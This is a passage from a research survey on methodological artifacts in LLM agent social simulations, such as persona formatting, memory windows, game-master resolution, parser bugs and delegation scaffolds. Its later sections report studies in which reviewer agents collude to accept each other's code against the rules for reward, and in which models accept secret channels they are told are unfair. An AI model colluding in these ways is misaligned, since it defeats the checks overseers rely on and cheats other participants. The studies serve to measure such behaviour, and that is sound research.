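The wording or layout of information in the prompt can also change its effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator none. Four models each played against copies of themselves and against four fixed strategies, with 30 runs per condition.

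The researchers gave all the players a persona with instructions to maximize their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behavior and adapt. They wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the bullets than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

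Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and changed only how the prompt presented the history of play, as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Most of the resulting shifts in cooperation were below 10 points. Their larger follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the separate comparisons, here in percentage points of cooperation between two copies of a model:

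| Model | Persona from prose to bullets | Persona from bullets to table | Largest difference between history formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | +74.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | +63.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −0.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −6.3 | 1.0 |

Part of the gap between the prose and the bullets could come from wording, because the two do not match exactly. The prose includes an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate command to "stay strategic and competitive". The bullets and the table are a cleaner comparison because they contain the same four phrases, and the table adds only labels such as "Goal". For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that change alone shifted cooperation by more than 60 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved almost identically with bullets and table, so its 36-point gap may come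 more from wording than layout.

The small effect of history format calls for caution because two copies of GPT-5.2 with the prose persona cooperated 98.2% of the time, and a history of almost unbroken cooperation leaves little to misread in any format. Against the fixed strategies, some of which defected often, the average effect was still no more than about 5 points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 13.8-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant, but it is too large to count as evidence of no effect.

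Testing one agent at a time would have been misleading about how the persona formats affect cooperation between agents. The table was the least cooperative format against fixed opponents, but the bulleted list was the least cooperative when two copies played each other. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose, so it must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose. Yet two copies with the table persona cooperated in about 97% of rounds.

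### Feed size and memory window in an echo chamber

Both papers also include a simulated social network of 100 agents, run for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on AI regulation, saw recent posts from its neighbors and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The main measure was stance assortativity, which is positive when agents interact with like-minded agents more often than chance would predict.

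In the first paper, doubling the feed from 5 posts to 10 raised GPT-5.2's assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, while extending the memory window from 2 rounds to 4 had no significant effect. The follow-up reported the following changes in assortativity, with asterisks for statistically significant ones:

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
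| Feed from 5 to 10 posts | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015* | +0.008 |
| Memory from 2 to 4 rounds | −0.009 | +0.063* | +0.080* | +0.092* |
| Persona from bullets to prose | −0.194* | −0.002 | −0.035* | −0.023 |

The feed-size effect in GPT-5.2 disappeared. The first paper did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the original result may have been due to chance, though a change in the setup could also explain the difference. The memory window still had no effect on GPT-5.2, but it affected the other three models, and in all three it changed assortativity more than the persona format did.

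Persona format remained the largest influence on GPT-5.2. Its agents chose the same type of action with both formats in 99.7% of matched decisions, but with the prose persona they directed more of their reposts and replies to agents with other opinions. The formats differed in wording as well as layout, since the bulleted persona gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose persona described it in words.

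In the prisoner's dilemma, punctuation affected results more than memory did, which most researchers would probably not have expected. In the echo chamber, memory had the larger effect for three of the four models. Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity separately for each simulation and each model. Ye and colleagues propose a taxonomy for such audits and warn that a non-significant result does not prove robustness.

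### Longer simulations

The prisoner's dilemma experiment provides little evidence about memory in long simulations. Ten rounds of play fit easily in a prompt, and every history format included every move. Scored retrieval can leave a fact out of the prompt altogether, which is a much bigger change than putting it in a table.

Experiments that vary the amount of history have found large effects. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They classed the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 92.1% with two rounds of history to 20.6% with 80. They repeated each setting only three times, and some averages are uncertain,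 but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to noise.

The same researchers also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. In a trust game between two copies of Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less often. An observer who didn't know about the memory setting might have attributed the difference to the agents' character.

Further evidence comes from Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*. They simulated 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby, for 500 steps. The agents remembered up to three past interactions with each opponent:

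| Interactions remembered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with assigned personalities | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Cooperation without personalities | 96% | 83% | 75% | 51% |

These results show that memory length can determine whether a simulated society looks cooperative. They are consistent with the small effects that Ye and colleagues found for history format, because adding past events, unlike reformatting them, gives an agent more evidence about its opponents. If the programmer picked the memory window for convenience, a finding that a model is untrustworthy may be an artifact of that choice.

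None of these experiments varied the weights or the number of memories in a scored-retrieval system. The closest is a classroom exercise by Van Duijn and colleagues, which compares the standard Generative Agents memory with a version biased toward negative events. They warn that a subtle change in the weighting can fundamentally alter how an agent acts, but the exercise only illustrates this effect and does not measure it. How much scored retrieval affects misbehavior in long safety simulations is still unknown, so anyone who uses it has to test its effect.

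### Testing memory and wording

The most direct test is to supply the missing memory by hand. Researchers can pause the simulation at a decision where John's prompt lacked the quota and replace the joke with his promise, which keeps the prompt about the same length. They then run the decision many times with each version. A third version, with an unrelated memory in place of the joke, shows whether any replacement would have the same effect. If John's catch falls to 8 tons only when the promise is present, he had forgotten the quota.

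Liu and colleagues did something similar in a trust game. They kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This showed that the content of the history, rather than its length, had suppressed cooperation. However, the invented records gave the agents false evidence that their partners were trustworthy. Restoring a promise that John really made avoids that problem.

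Replaying single decisions takes little compute, but it can't show whether the lake survives. To find out, researchers need to compare complete runs in which the quota is always in the prompt with complete runs that use ordinary retrieval. If the lake survives only when the quota is always in the prompt, the collapse depends on retrieval.

Varying the number of memories, for instance 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, shows whether the default is a special case. The researchers should plot violations alongside the share of prompts that contain the quota. If violations stop falling once nearly every prompt includes it, forgetting was probably the main cause. If they keep changing after that, the agents are responding to something else in the longer prompt, such as a record of other fishers' large catches.

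Changing the memory design is a broader test. The full history of twelve simulated months of fishing fits in many current models' context windows, and giving agents all of it rules out retrieval failures. But full history isn't a neutral baseline, because Liu and colleagues found that long histories can themselves reduce cooperation. A result that holds with full history, a recent window and scored retrieval would be much stronger evidence than a good result with only one of them.

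Researchers can also swap memories between agents. If Kate begins to over-fish after receiving John's memories, his experiences are at least part of the cause. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a swap in a society of fifty agents. When an agent with an authoritarian persona received an ordinary agent's memories, or the reverse, its measured behavior fell between that of the authoritarian and ordinary agents. The swap did not fully separate memory from persona, because each agent had written its memories in its own persona's voice.

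To test the effect of formatting, researchers should change the layout of the persona and the memories while keeping the wording the same. They should test several models with the whole group playing, because GPT-5.2's response to the table persona depended heavily on its opponent. They should also vary persona and memory together. In the experiment by Hishiki and colleagues, assigning personalities lowered cooperation by 6 points when agents had no memory, but by 57 points when they remembered a single interaction.

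## Event resolution, parsing and delegation

John's answer affects the lake only after the software interprets it. A parser or another language model reads his text, and a rule converts it into a catch. In some frameworks, other agents handle the decision first. Any of these stages can change a catch of 10 tons to a different number.

### How a game master resolves an action

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, describe the game master in the first version of Concordia. It keeps some quantities, such as money or fish, as "grounded variables" that ordinary Python code tracks. Players act in a random order, and one fishing trip goes roughly like this:

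1. The game master's components update their descriptions of the world and send John the parts he is allowed to see, such as the size of the stock.
2. John's model replies in English, for example "John takes his boat out and catches about 10 tons."
3. The components receive this attempt and update again, before anything has happened in the world.
4. The game master collects the components' descriptions in a prompt, and its language model reasons its way to an event statement, such as "John came back at noon with 10 tons of cod."
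5. The components read the event statement. One subtracts 10 tons from the stock, and another may tell Kate what she saw from the pier.
6. If any component signals that the episode is over, the run ends. Otherwise the next player acts.

John's sentence in step 2 describes only what he attempts. A language model writes the event statement in step 4, which determines what happened. The model can exaggerate, turning "about 10 tons" into "a heavy haul of 12". It can soften Kate's attempt to take 40 tons by having her net tear. It can also invent a motive, so that a trip after dark becomes poaching.

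Small changes of this kind can reverse a result. If all five fishers try to take 11 tons a month, the lake should be empty by the start of the fifth month. If the game master narrates each catch as "a modest 10 tons", the lake stays full all year and all five fishers look responsible in the record. Conversely, adding one ton to a single fisher's catch every month collapses a sustainable fishery.

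The later steps can go wrong too. When the game master judges that a player did not witness an event, it sends that player no observation. Luke can't retaliate against a catch he never heard about, so the group may look more peaceful than it would if the game master had judged differently. The game master also has the same type of associative memory as the agents. If its own prompt lacks the quota, it may treat a 12-ton catch as unremarkable.

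Some game masters may favor conflict by design. In their 2025 account of Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a "Dramatist" use of the library, which aims to produce a good story and puts narrative satisfaction ahead of procedural consistency when resolving events. Betrayal makes a better story than twelve uneventful months of fishing, so a safety researcher who reuses a game master built for storytelling may be measuring its bias toward dramatic events. Results are also confounded when one model plays both the fishers and the game master, because changing the model changes both roles, and a ranking of models will combine the two effects.

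Orogat and colleagues measured the overhead of this type of resolution. Given the question "What is 2+2?", Concordia made about three model calls, took a median of 30.6 seconds and produced around 100,000 characters of output. Their own minimal framework, in which code applies each validated action, needed one call and about half a second. They attributed the extra time to Concordia's implementation, not to the idea of a shared environment. Their experiment doesn't show how often a game master gets an event wrong.

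### Resolution by fixed code

Researchers can remove much of the interpretation without giving up the game master. Concordia lets them specify the form of an agent's answer, such as a number or a choice between options. John can then supply a figure, a Python component can subtract it, and the language model only has to describe the scene. Vezhnevets and colleagues also suggest a nested design for a fishing village, in which a component checks whether an agent's activity involves fishing and, if so, starts a second game master with a faster clock for the details. The check could misclassify an activity, however, and if it doesn't recognize "John goes to see to his nets" as fishing, John catches nothing and appears to be showing restraint.

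Fixed code gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can read the rule. The rule still has to come from somewhere, though. Suppose each of the five fishers asks for 30 tons from a full lake. They want 150 tons and there are only 100, so the program has to ration:

| Rule | 1st fisher | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
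| Proportional rationing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| First come, first served, rejecting requests that exceed the remaining stock | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

All five fishers made the same request. Under the first rule, three of them seem greedy, one takes exactly the sustainable share of 10 tons, and one gets nothing. Under proportional rationing, all five get equal shares. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality toward 1, is 0.32 under the first rule and 0 under proportional rationing. A study that counts over-fishing by the size of the catch would report 60% over-fishing under the first rule and 100% under proportional rationing.

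The third rule, which rejects an impossible request, leaves 10 tons in the lake. These double to 20, so the run continues into February instead of ending in January as it does under the other two rules. Many programmers would regard such a rejection as ordinary input checking, and Concordia's game master likewise tells agents when an action is invalid.

GovSim hands out fish at random, one ton at a time, which would give each fisher about 20 tons, with some variation. This avoids favoring agents that come first in the program's list, but it also leaves out the order in which boats would reach a real lake. As with turn order, the right rule depends on the setting. In a harbor where early boats get the fish, roughly equal shares would be an artifact of the simulation.

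The consequences can carry into later rounds when the agents learn one another's catches. In a game with a resource that refills from outside, the fifth fisher would start the next round having seen three others take 30 tons each while he got none, and might ask for more. Proportional rationing would give him no such reason, so the two groups could start making different requests even though their first requests were identical.

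### When the parser cannot read an answer

A program that expects a number or a choice has to do something when it can't find one. Consider agents that choose between cooperating and defecting. They truly defect in 5% of rounds, and 4% of their outputs fail to parse, whatever the agent had chosen. If the program's default action is "defect", the recorded rate is

0.96 × 5% + 4% = 8.8%.

Over ten rounds, the chance that an agent defects at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance of at least one recorded defection is 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or 60%. Other ways of handling the same outputs give different figures:

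| Handling of unreadable answers | Recorded defection rate | Chance of at least one recorded defection in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enter "defect" | 8.8% | 60% |
| Ask again until the answer is readable | 5.0% | 40% |
| Enter "cooperate" | 4.8% | 39% |

The middle row assumes that a second attempt has the same 5% chance of defection as the first.

These figures apply before the other agents react. A parse failure creates a false defection only if the agent had chosen to cooperate, which happens in 4% × 95%, or 3.8%, of decisions. In a group of five, the chance of at least one false defection within ten rounds is 1 − 0.962⁵⁰, or 86%. If the other agents answer defection with defection, the false defection will lead to genuine ones. Correcting the false entry after the run won't remove these, because the agents did choose to defect.

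Unreadable answers may also differ from readable ones, for example if agents that plan to defect write longer justifications and hit the output limit more often. Suppose the true defection rate is 5% and half of the unreadable answers are defections. Leaving out the unreadable answers would then give a rate of 3.1%. Counting them all as cooperation would give 3%, and counting them all as defection would give 7%. If unreadable answers are the only errors, the true rate for the decisions the agents made lies between the last two figures, so a paper can report both as bounds.

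How often outputs fail depends on the model and the task. Orogat and colleagues tested CrewAI's planning feature, which requires a plan in a fixed format, and found that the small model Qwen-7B broke the format on 84.7% of grade-school math questions. GPT-OSS-20B did so on 2.4% of those questions but on 49% of a harder set. Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 never did. Current frontier models are unlikely to fail at a simple format, but researchers who compare them with small models could easily mistake a difference in formatting for a difference in character.

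A parser can also misread a valid answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes such a bug in a side experiment on commercial agent frameworks. The parser looked for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so it read the pronoun "I" as the chosen option in replies that began "I can determine that...". Agents built with the OpenAI Agents SDK tended to write long replies, while CrewAI agents tended to give a single letter, so the bug produced a 48-percentage-point gap between the two frameworks on a test of factual knowledge. Restricting the parser to valid letters reduced the gap to 15 points, which Gringras attributes to the remaining differences in response format.

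A choice between two reasonable parsing rules can matter as much as a bug. Llama 4 Maverick often reasons at length and mentions several options before settling on one. Taking the last valid answer in its reply instead of the first raised its accuracy on a bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%. Similarly, if John replies in the fishery simulation, "I could take 20 tons, but 10 would be safer," a parser that takes the first number records him as over-fishing.

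The provider that serves a model may affect the failure rate. In the main experiment, 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers were unreadable through OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% through Google's Vertex AI. The OpenRouter calls had a limit of 1,024 output tokens, which some replies reached. The limit is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference, because the two providers may not have handled the same mix of questions.

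### Delegation

In some frameworks one agent passes part of its task to others, which see only what it sends them. Gringras tested how much this affects safety scores, using six leading models from early 2026 and four sets of benchmark questions. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, the study's term for the code around a model:

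- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

The experiment produced 60,112 scored evaluations:

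| Setup | Safe answers | Change from direct prompting, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent with critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and the critic fell within ±2 points of direct prompting, the margin Gringras had set in advance for an equivalence test. Map-reduce caused about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

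Much of that loss probably occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. When Gringras traced 150 questions through map-reduce, the options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that the workers received. Without the options, the workers answered an open question, and the final call then had to match their answers to options they had not been given.

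To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The added instruction may account for some of the recovery. A smaller comparison also supports the explanation, and shows that programs with the same named architecture can differ greatly in what they pass to workers. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, the study's own map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain map-reduce chain that showed workers the original question lowered it by 4.

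The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows changes from direct prompting in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning safer answers:

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
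| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |

On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 much worse and Llama 4 much better. The average change across models was only +0.4 points. An experimenter who checked a new framework with one model, or looked only at the average, could conclude that the framework was harmless.

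Parse failures account for some of these changes. Map-reduce raised Opus's share of unreadable multiple-choice answers from 0.3% to 5.7%. Opus lost 14.7 points on those questions when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, and 10.7 points when they were excluded. Gemini's change under ReAct went from −1.6 to +0.6 points when unreadable answers were excluded rather than counted as unsafe.

The critic's small average effect also combines a rise in accuracy on some bias questions with a larger fall on others. When the passage didn't give enough information and the correct answer was "unknown", accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% with the critic. When the passage stated the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up with chains of four calls, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions by 2.3 to 22.0 points in all six models. Chains of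 the same length with minimal instructions changed it by less than 4 points. The reviewer's instructions therefore mattered more than the extra steps. A CrewAI manager told to watch for greed might similarly send back catches that were within the quota.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tests models on benchmark questions rather than in open-ended societies. Its agents don't share a lake, have no history with one another and can't retaliate, so the 7.3-point loss doesn't estimate how much delegation would change over-fishing. The scaffolds were also basic versions, and Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points. The mechanism is the part most likely to carry over. If a framework splits John's decision into "How many fish are in the lake?" and "How much can the boat hold?", both workers can answer without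 seeing the 8-ton quota. The final call's prompt may include the quota, but it also includes a worker's confident answer of 30 tons.

### Testing the path from answer to event

The first safeguard is to score attempts separately from outcomes. For each decision, the log should hold the agent's raw text, the action the parser extracted, the event the resolver produced and the change in the fish stock. In the rationing example, the rate of attempted over-fishing is 100% under every rule, regardless of the size of the catches. If harm occurs without a matching attempt, that suggests the parser or the resolver caused it. When an attempt causes no harm, the resolver may have softened it, or the lake may have run out of fish. Researchers should therefore use attempts to judge what the agents are disposed to do and outcomes to judge whether the group keeps its fish.

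Researchers can then replace the game master. The method that takes the least compute is to record the attempts from finished runs and give the same attempts, in the same situations, to fixed code and to a second language model. Any disagreement must come from the resolvers or from randomness in their output, and resolving each attempt several times with the same model shows how much is due to randomness. Even a low error rate matters, because a full run of the fishery contains 60 decisions, and a game master that resolves 2% of them incorrectly has a 70% chance of at least one mistake per run. Researchers can also swap the names or personas attached to identical attempts to test whether the game master treats a "greedy" John more harshly than a "kind" Kate.

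Replaying attempts leaves out the agents' reactions, so complete runs with each resolver have to follow. Code is the natural replacement for the game master in resolving catches, but it can't easily judge whether a speech at the monthly meeting was a threat or a lie. For speeches, a different model can take over as game master, and people can check a sample of its event statements against what the agents wrote.

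Papers rarely report parse failures, but the results should include them, broken down by model, agent and condition. Calculating the main result twice, counting failures first as misbehavior and then as good behavior, shows whether they could explain it. When a reply can't be parsed during a run, asking the agent again is safer than entering a default action, provided the log keeps the first answer and the number of retries. Gringras read the raw prompts and replies and found both the pronoun bug and a second bug, which had left the answer options out of the prompts. The second bug had made it look as if commercial frameworks stopped models from ever admitting uncertainty. A comparison of 18 ways of analyzing the main data could not have caught either bug, because both occurred before the analysis.

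For delegation, researchers should compare what the first agent received with what each later agent received. They can list the facts the decision depends on, such as the stock, the quota and the number of fishers, and search every prompt for them. If the quota is in John's prompt but reaches only 2% of his workers, researchers should restore it to the missing prompts and run the simulation again. This search can confirm that an agent received the text but can't show whether the agent took it into account.

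## Control runs within one framework

Swapping the scheduler, the memory rule or the game master tests a part that somebody already suspects. When a simulated lake collapses and nobody suspects a particular part, control runs can narrow the search without a second framework. Scripted agents are a sensible first control because they need no model calls, and because a framework that produces misbehavior with them will distort every later test. The next controls are agents run on their own, placebos, branches from a saved state, and replays of a particular incident.

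### Scripted agents

A scripted agent follows a fixed rule, so its correct behavior is known in advance. If the record shows misbehavior that the rule doesn't produce, the framework or the scoring caused it. The script should write its decision as a sentence, as a model would, because passing a bare number straight to the code would bypass the parser.

Different scripts expose different faults. Four are useful for the fishery:

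| What each scripted fisher does | Correct result with simultaneous choices | Where to look if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for 10 tons | The lake stays at 100 tons all year | Parser, resolver or regrowth code |
| Asks for 10 tons, except John, who asks for 11 | The lake empties in month 6 | Missed or miscounted catches |
| Asks for 20% of the stock in its prompt | The lake empties in month 1 | Scheduler |
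| Takes the quota in its prompt (8 tons), or 10 tons if it finds none | Every catch is 8 tons | Memory retrieval |

The run in which John asks for 11 tons also tests the scoring. By February the stock is down to 98 tons and an equal share of the sustainable catch is down to 9.8 tons, so from then on all five fishers count as over-fishing. By the time the lake is empty, there are 26 cases of over-fishing in 30 decisions, and 20 of them belong to fishers who never asked for more than 10 tons. A researcher may want to count those 20, since a careful fisher would have cut back, but they aren't evidence of greed.

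A script can be too mild to reveal a difference between acting together and acting in turn. If five fishers each take a tenth of the stock they see, the lake refills either way. When they act in turn, they leave 59 tons, which regrow to the 100-ton limit.

Scripted runs use almost no resources, so researchers can do thousands of them. If an error occurs at random, 60 error-free decisions are still compatible with an error rate of almost 5%, while 3,000 lower the upper limit to about 0.1%.

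A scripted version of a simulation also shows whether a result needs a language model. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) rebuilt ten classic agent-based models, including Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, a traffic model and a prisoner's dilemma tournament. It ran each with its original rules and with language models, which received the same observations and chose from the same types of action. Every run's consistency score was one minus the root-mean-square relative deviation from the rule-based model's average results. A run with two outcome measures, one exactly right and one off by 10%, would score 0.93.

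The rule-based models scored 0.911 against their own averages, because chance makes every run a little different. GPT-4o scored 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. Without the rule-based score for comparison, a reader might blame the language models for a deviation that is mostly due to chance. The results varied by task. All three language models fell well below the rule-based score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, where fixed strategies leave almost no room for chance, but they matched or exceeded it in a model of opinion dynamics. Each language model had only three runs per task, compared with ten for the rule-based models.

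In a safety study, close agreement between scripted agents and language models is a warning that the simulation's setup may be producing the result. Mild preferences are enough to produce segregation in Schelling's model, and the language-model residents reached the same segregated pattern as the scripted ones. Segregation there is therefore weak evidence that a model is prejudiced. Similarly, if five fishers following a fixed, reasonable rule drain the lake, then language models draining it is weak evidence of greed.

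A clean scripted run does not rule out every artifact. Scripted agents act the same however a prompt is worded, so they can't reveal that a persona written as bullets makes a model less cooperative than one written as a table. If a language model writes the fishers' memories, the scripted test is no longer fully predictable, so the first scripted runs should store events word for word.

### Agents on their own

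Some misbehavior that looks social also appears in a single agent. Suppose John fishes alone on a lake that holds 20 tons, so that his sustainable catch is still 10 tons a month. If he empties it, neither collusion nor rivalry can be the reason, and he may have misjudged how fast fish regrow. If he keeps the lake full alone but over-fishes in a group, the group matters, though not necessarily because of anything the others did. His incentives are also different in a group, because he can lose fish to others.

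Scripted companions avoid that problem because John's catches can't provoke them into taking more. He reads about an ordinary lake with four other fishers, who each take 10 tons and send prewritten messages. The test therefore separates his own response to the situation from a spiral of retaliation. The messages are the weak point, because a model may notice that nobody answers its questions and conclude that it is in a test.

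*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) runs a partial version of this control in a game with two agents, Alice and Bob. Each checks a piece of Python code, then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only based on its partner's complete log, but logs run to thousands of characters and a message can hold only 200, so the only compliant verdict is to reject. The reward usually favors accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

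In a side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono took ten colluding pairs and cut off all messages between them. The agents accepted in 4 of 60 verdicts, compared with 50 of 60 when the same pairs could exchange messages. The agents evidently needed to receive a message before they would waive the rule. However, cutting off messages removed both the partner's influence and the only evidence about the work, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The agents also remembered their earlier exchanges.

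### Placebos

A placebo run copies everything about a treatment except the factor being tested. Suppose John and Kate get a private channel and the lake collapses. Besides secrecy, the channel gave them a longer prompt, more conversation and a hint that the researchers expected them to use it. A good placebo would be a channel that all five fishers can read, with the same invitation and the same number of messages. If the lake collapses just as often with the public channel, secrecy was not the cause.

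*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered models two tools for a bluffing card game: a secret channel to one other player, and secret strategic hints shared with that player. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, even when the offer described the tools as unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer that used this description but accepted many neutrally worded ones.

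Those two models might have accepted any tool that came without a warning. To check, Zeng and Rudzicz offered eight models two harmless tools in similar neutral wording, one for analyzing play and one for general advice, both available to every player. They made 100 offers of each:

| Model | Harmless analysis | Harmless advice | Secret channel | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
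| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 37% | 100% | 49% |
| Each of the six others | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that indiscriminate compliance doesn't explain why the two models accepted the secret tools. The evidence is strong for Qwen, and for Claude with the channel, but chance could explain the gap between Claude's rates for harmless advice and secret hints (p ≈ 0.09 in a simple comparison of proportions). The other six models accepted everything, so the neutral offers can't distinguish willingness to collude from indiscriminate compliance in those models.

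The placebo was also an imperfect match. Accepting a secret tool meant choosing a partner, while accepting a harmless one did not. The harmless tools gave no player an advantage, so a model playing to win had less reason to take them. The result also depended on wording. Qwen accepted similar tools every time when the offer came from the game's designer with an assurance of fairness.

Zeng and Rudzicz used runs of the games without any tool as the control. In the card game, the two colluding players challenged others at a rate of 97.6% before they got the secret channel and 30.7% afterwards. At the same point in the runs without a tool, the rate went from 96.1% to 96.2%, so the drop was not due to time passing.

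That control leaves a question open in their second game, Cleanup. Players collect apples, have to keep a river clean so that apples grow, and can freeze a neighbor for five steps. After two players got the secret channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, and they almost stopped cleaning and freezing. Yet the colluders tried to freeze others exactly as often as before, and their own scores did not rise. Better-aimed freezing could explain the collapse, but so could a fault in how the program treated the other two players once the channel was on. A run without the channel can't distinguish these explanations because it never executes the channel's code, but a run with a dummy channel that carries irrelevant messages could.

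### Branching from a saved state

Two separate runs can differ in many ways besides the change under study. Branching removes most of those differences. Researchers save a run at one moment and continue it several times, changing one thing in each continuation.

Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted together for the second time. There were 15 histories for each of three models, and each one resumed under every condition. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

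| Change at the branch point | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
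| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6-Luna pairs didn't collude every time even in the unchanged branches, so a rate of 78% after a silent stop is little evidence of an effect. Even the fall to 56% was inconsistent, with less collusion in only 8 of the 15 histories (p = 0.11). Deleting all memory ended collusion in every history, although the task and models stayed the same. The collusion therefore persisted because of the agents' record of the past.

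The choice of measure also matters. Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts in the three models. Someone who counted only joint acceptances would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Agents might also just repeat whatever they did last. Cahyono tested this by cutting histories off before the first joint acceptance, when they consisted mostly of rejections, and changing the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. For each model, at least 29 of the 30 first verdicts were acceptances, so the habit of rejecting did not persist. Once complete logs could get through, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were not accepting everything either.

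Branching is informative only if fresh agents behave differently from the agents under study. Two of Cahyono's pilots in simulated markets did not meet this condition. In a market with two firms, fresh firms set prices above the monopoly level, so replacing a colluding firm ended the "collusion" by raising prices further. In an auction, sellers with no memory read the public record of trades and matched the old price. The same could happen in the fishery, where deleting the fishers' memories won't produce a clean start if the software still shows them last year's catches.

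Cahyono branched only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Persistence also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs answered database questions instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

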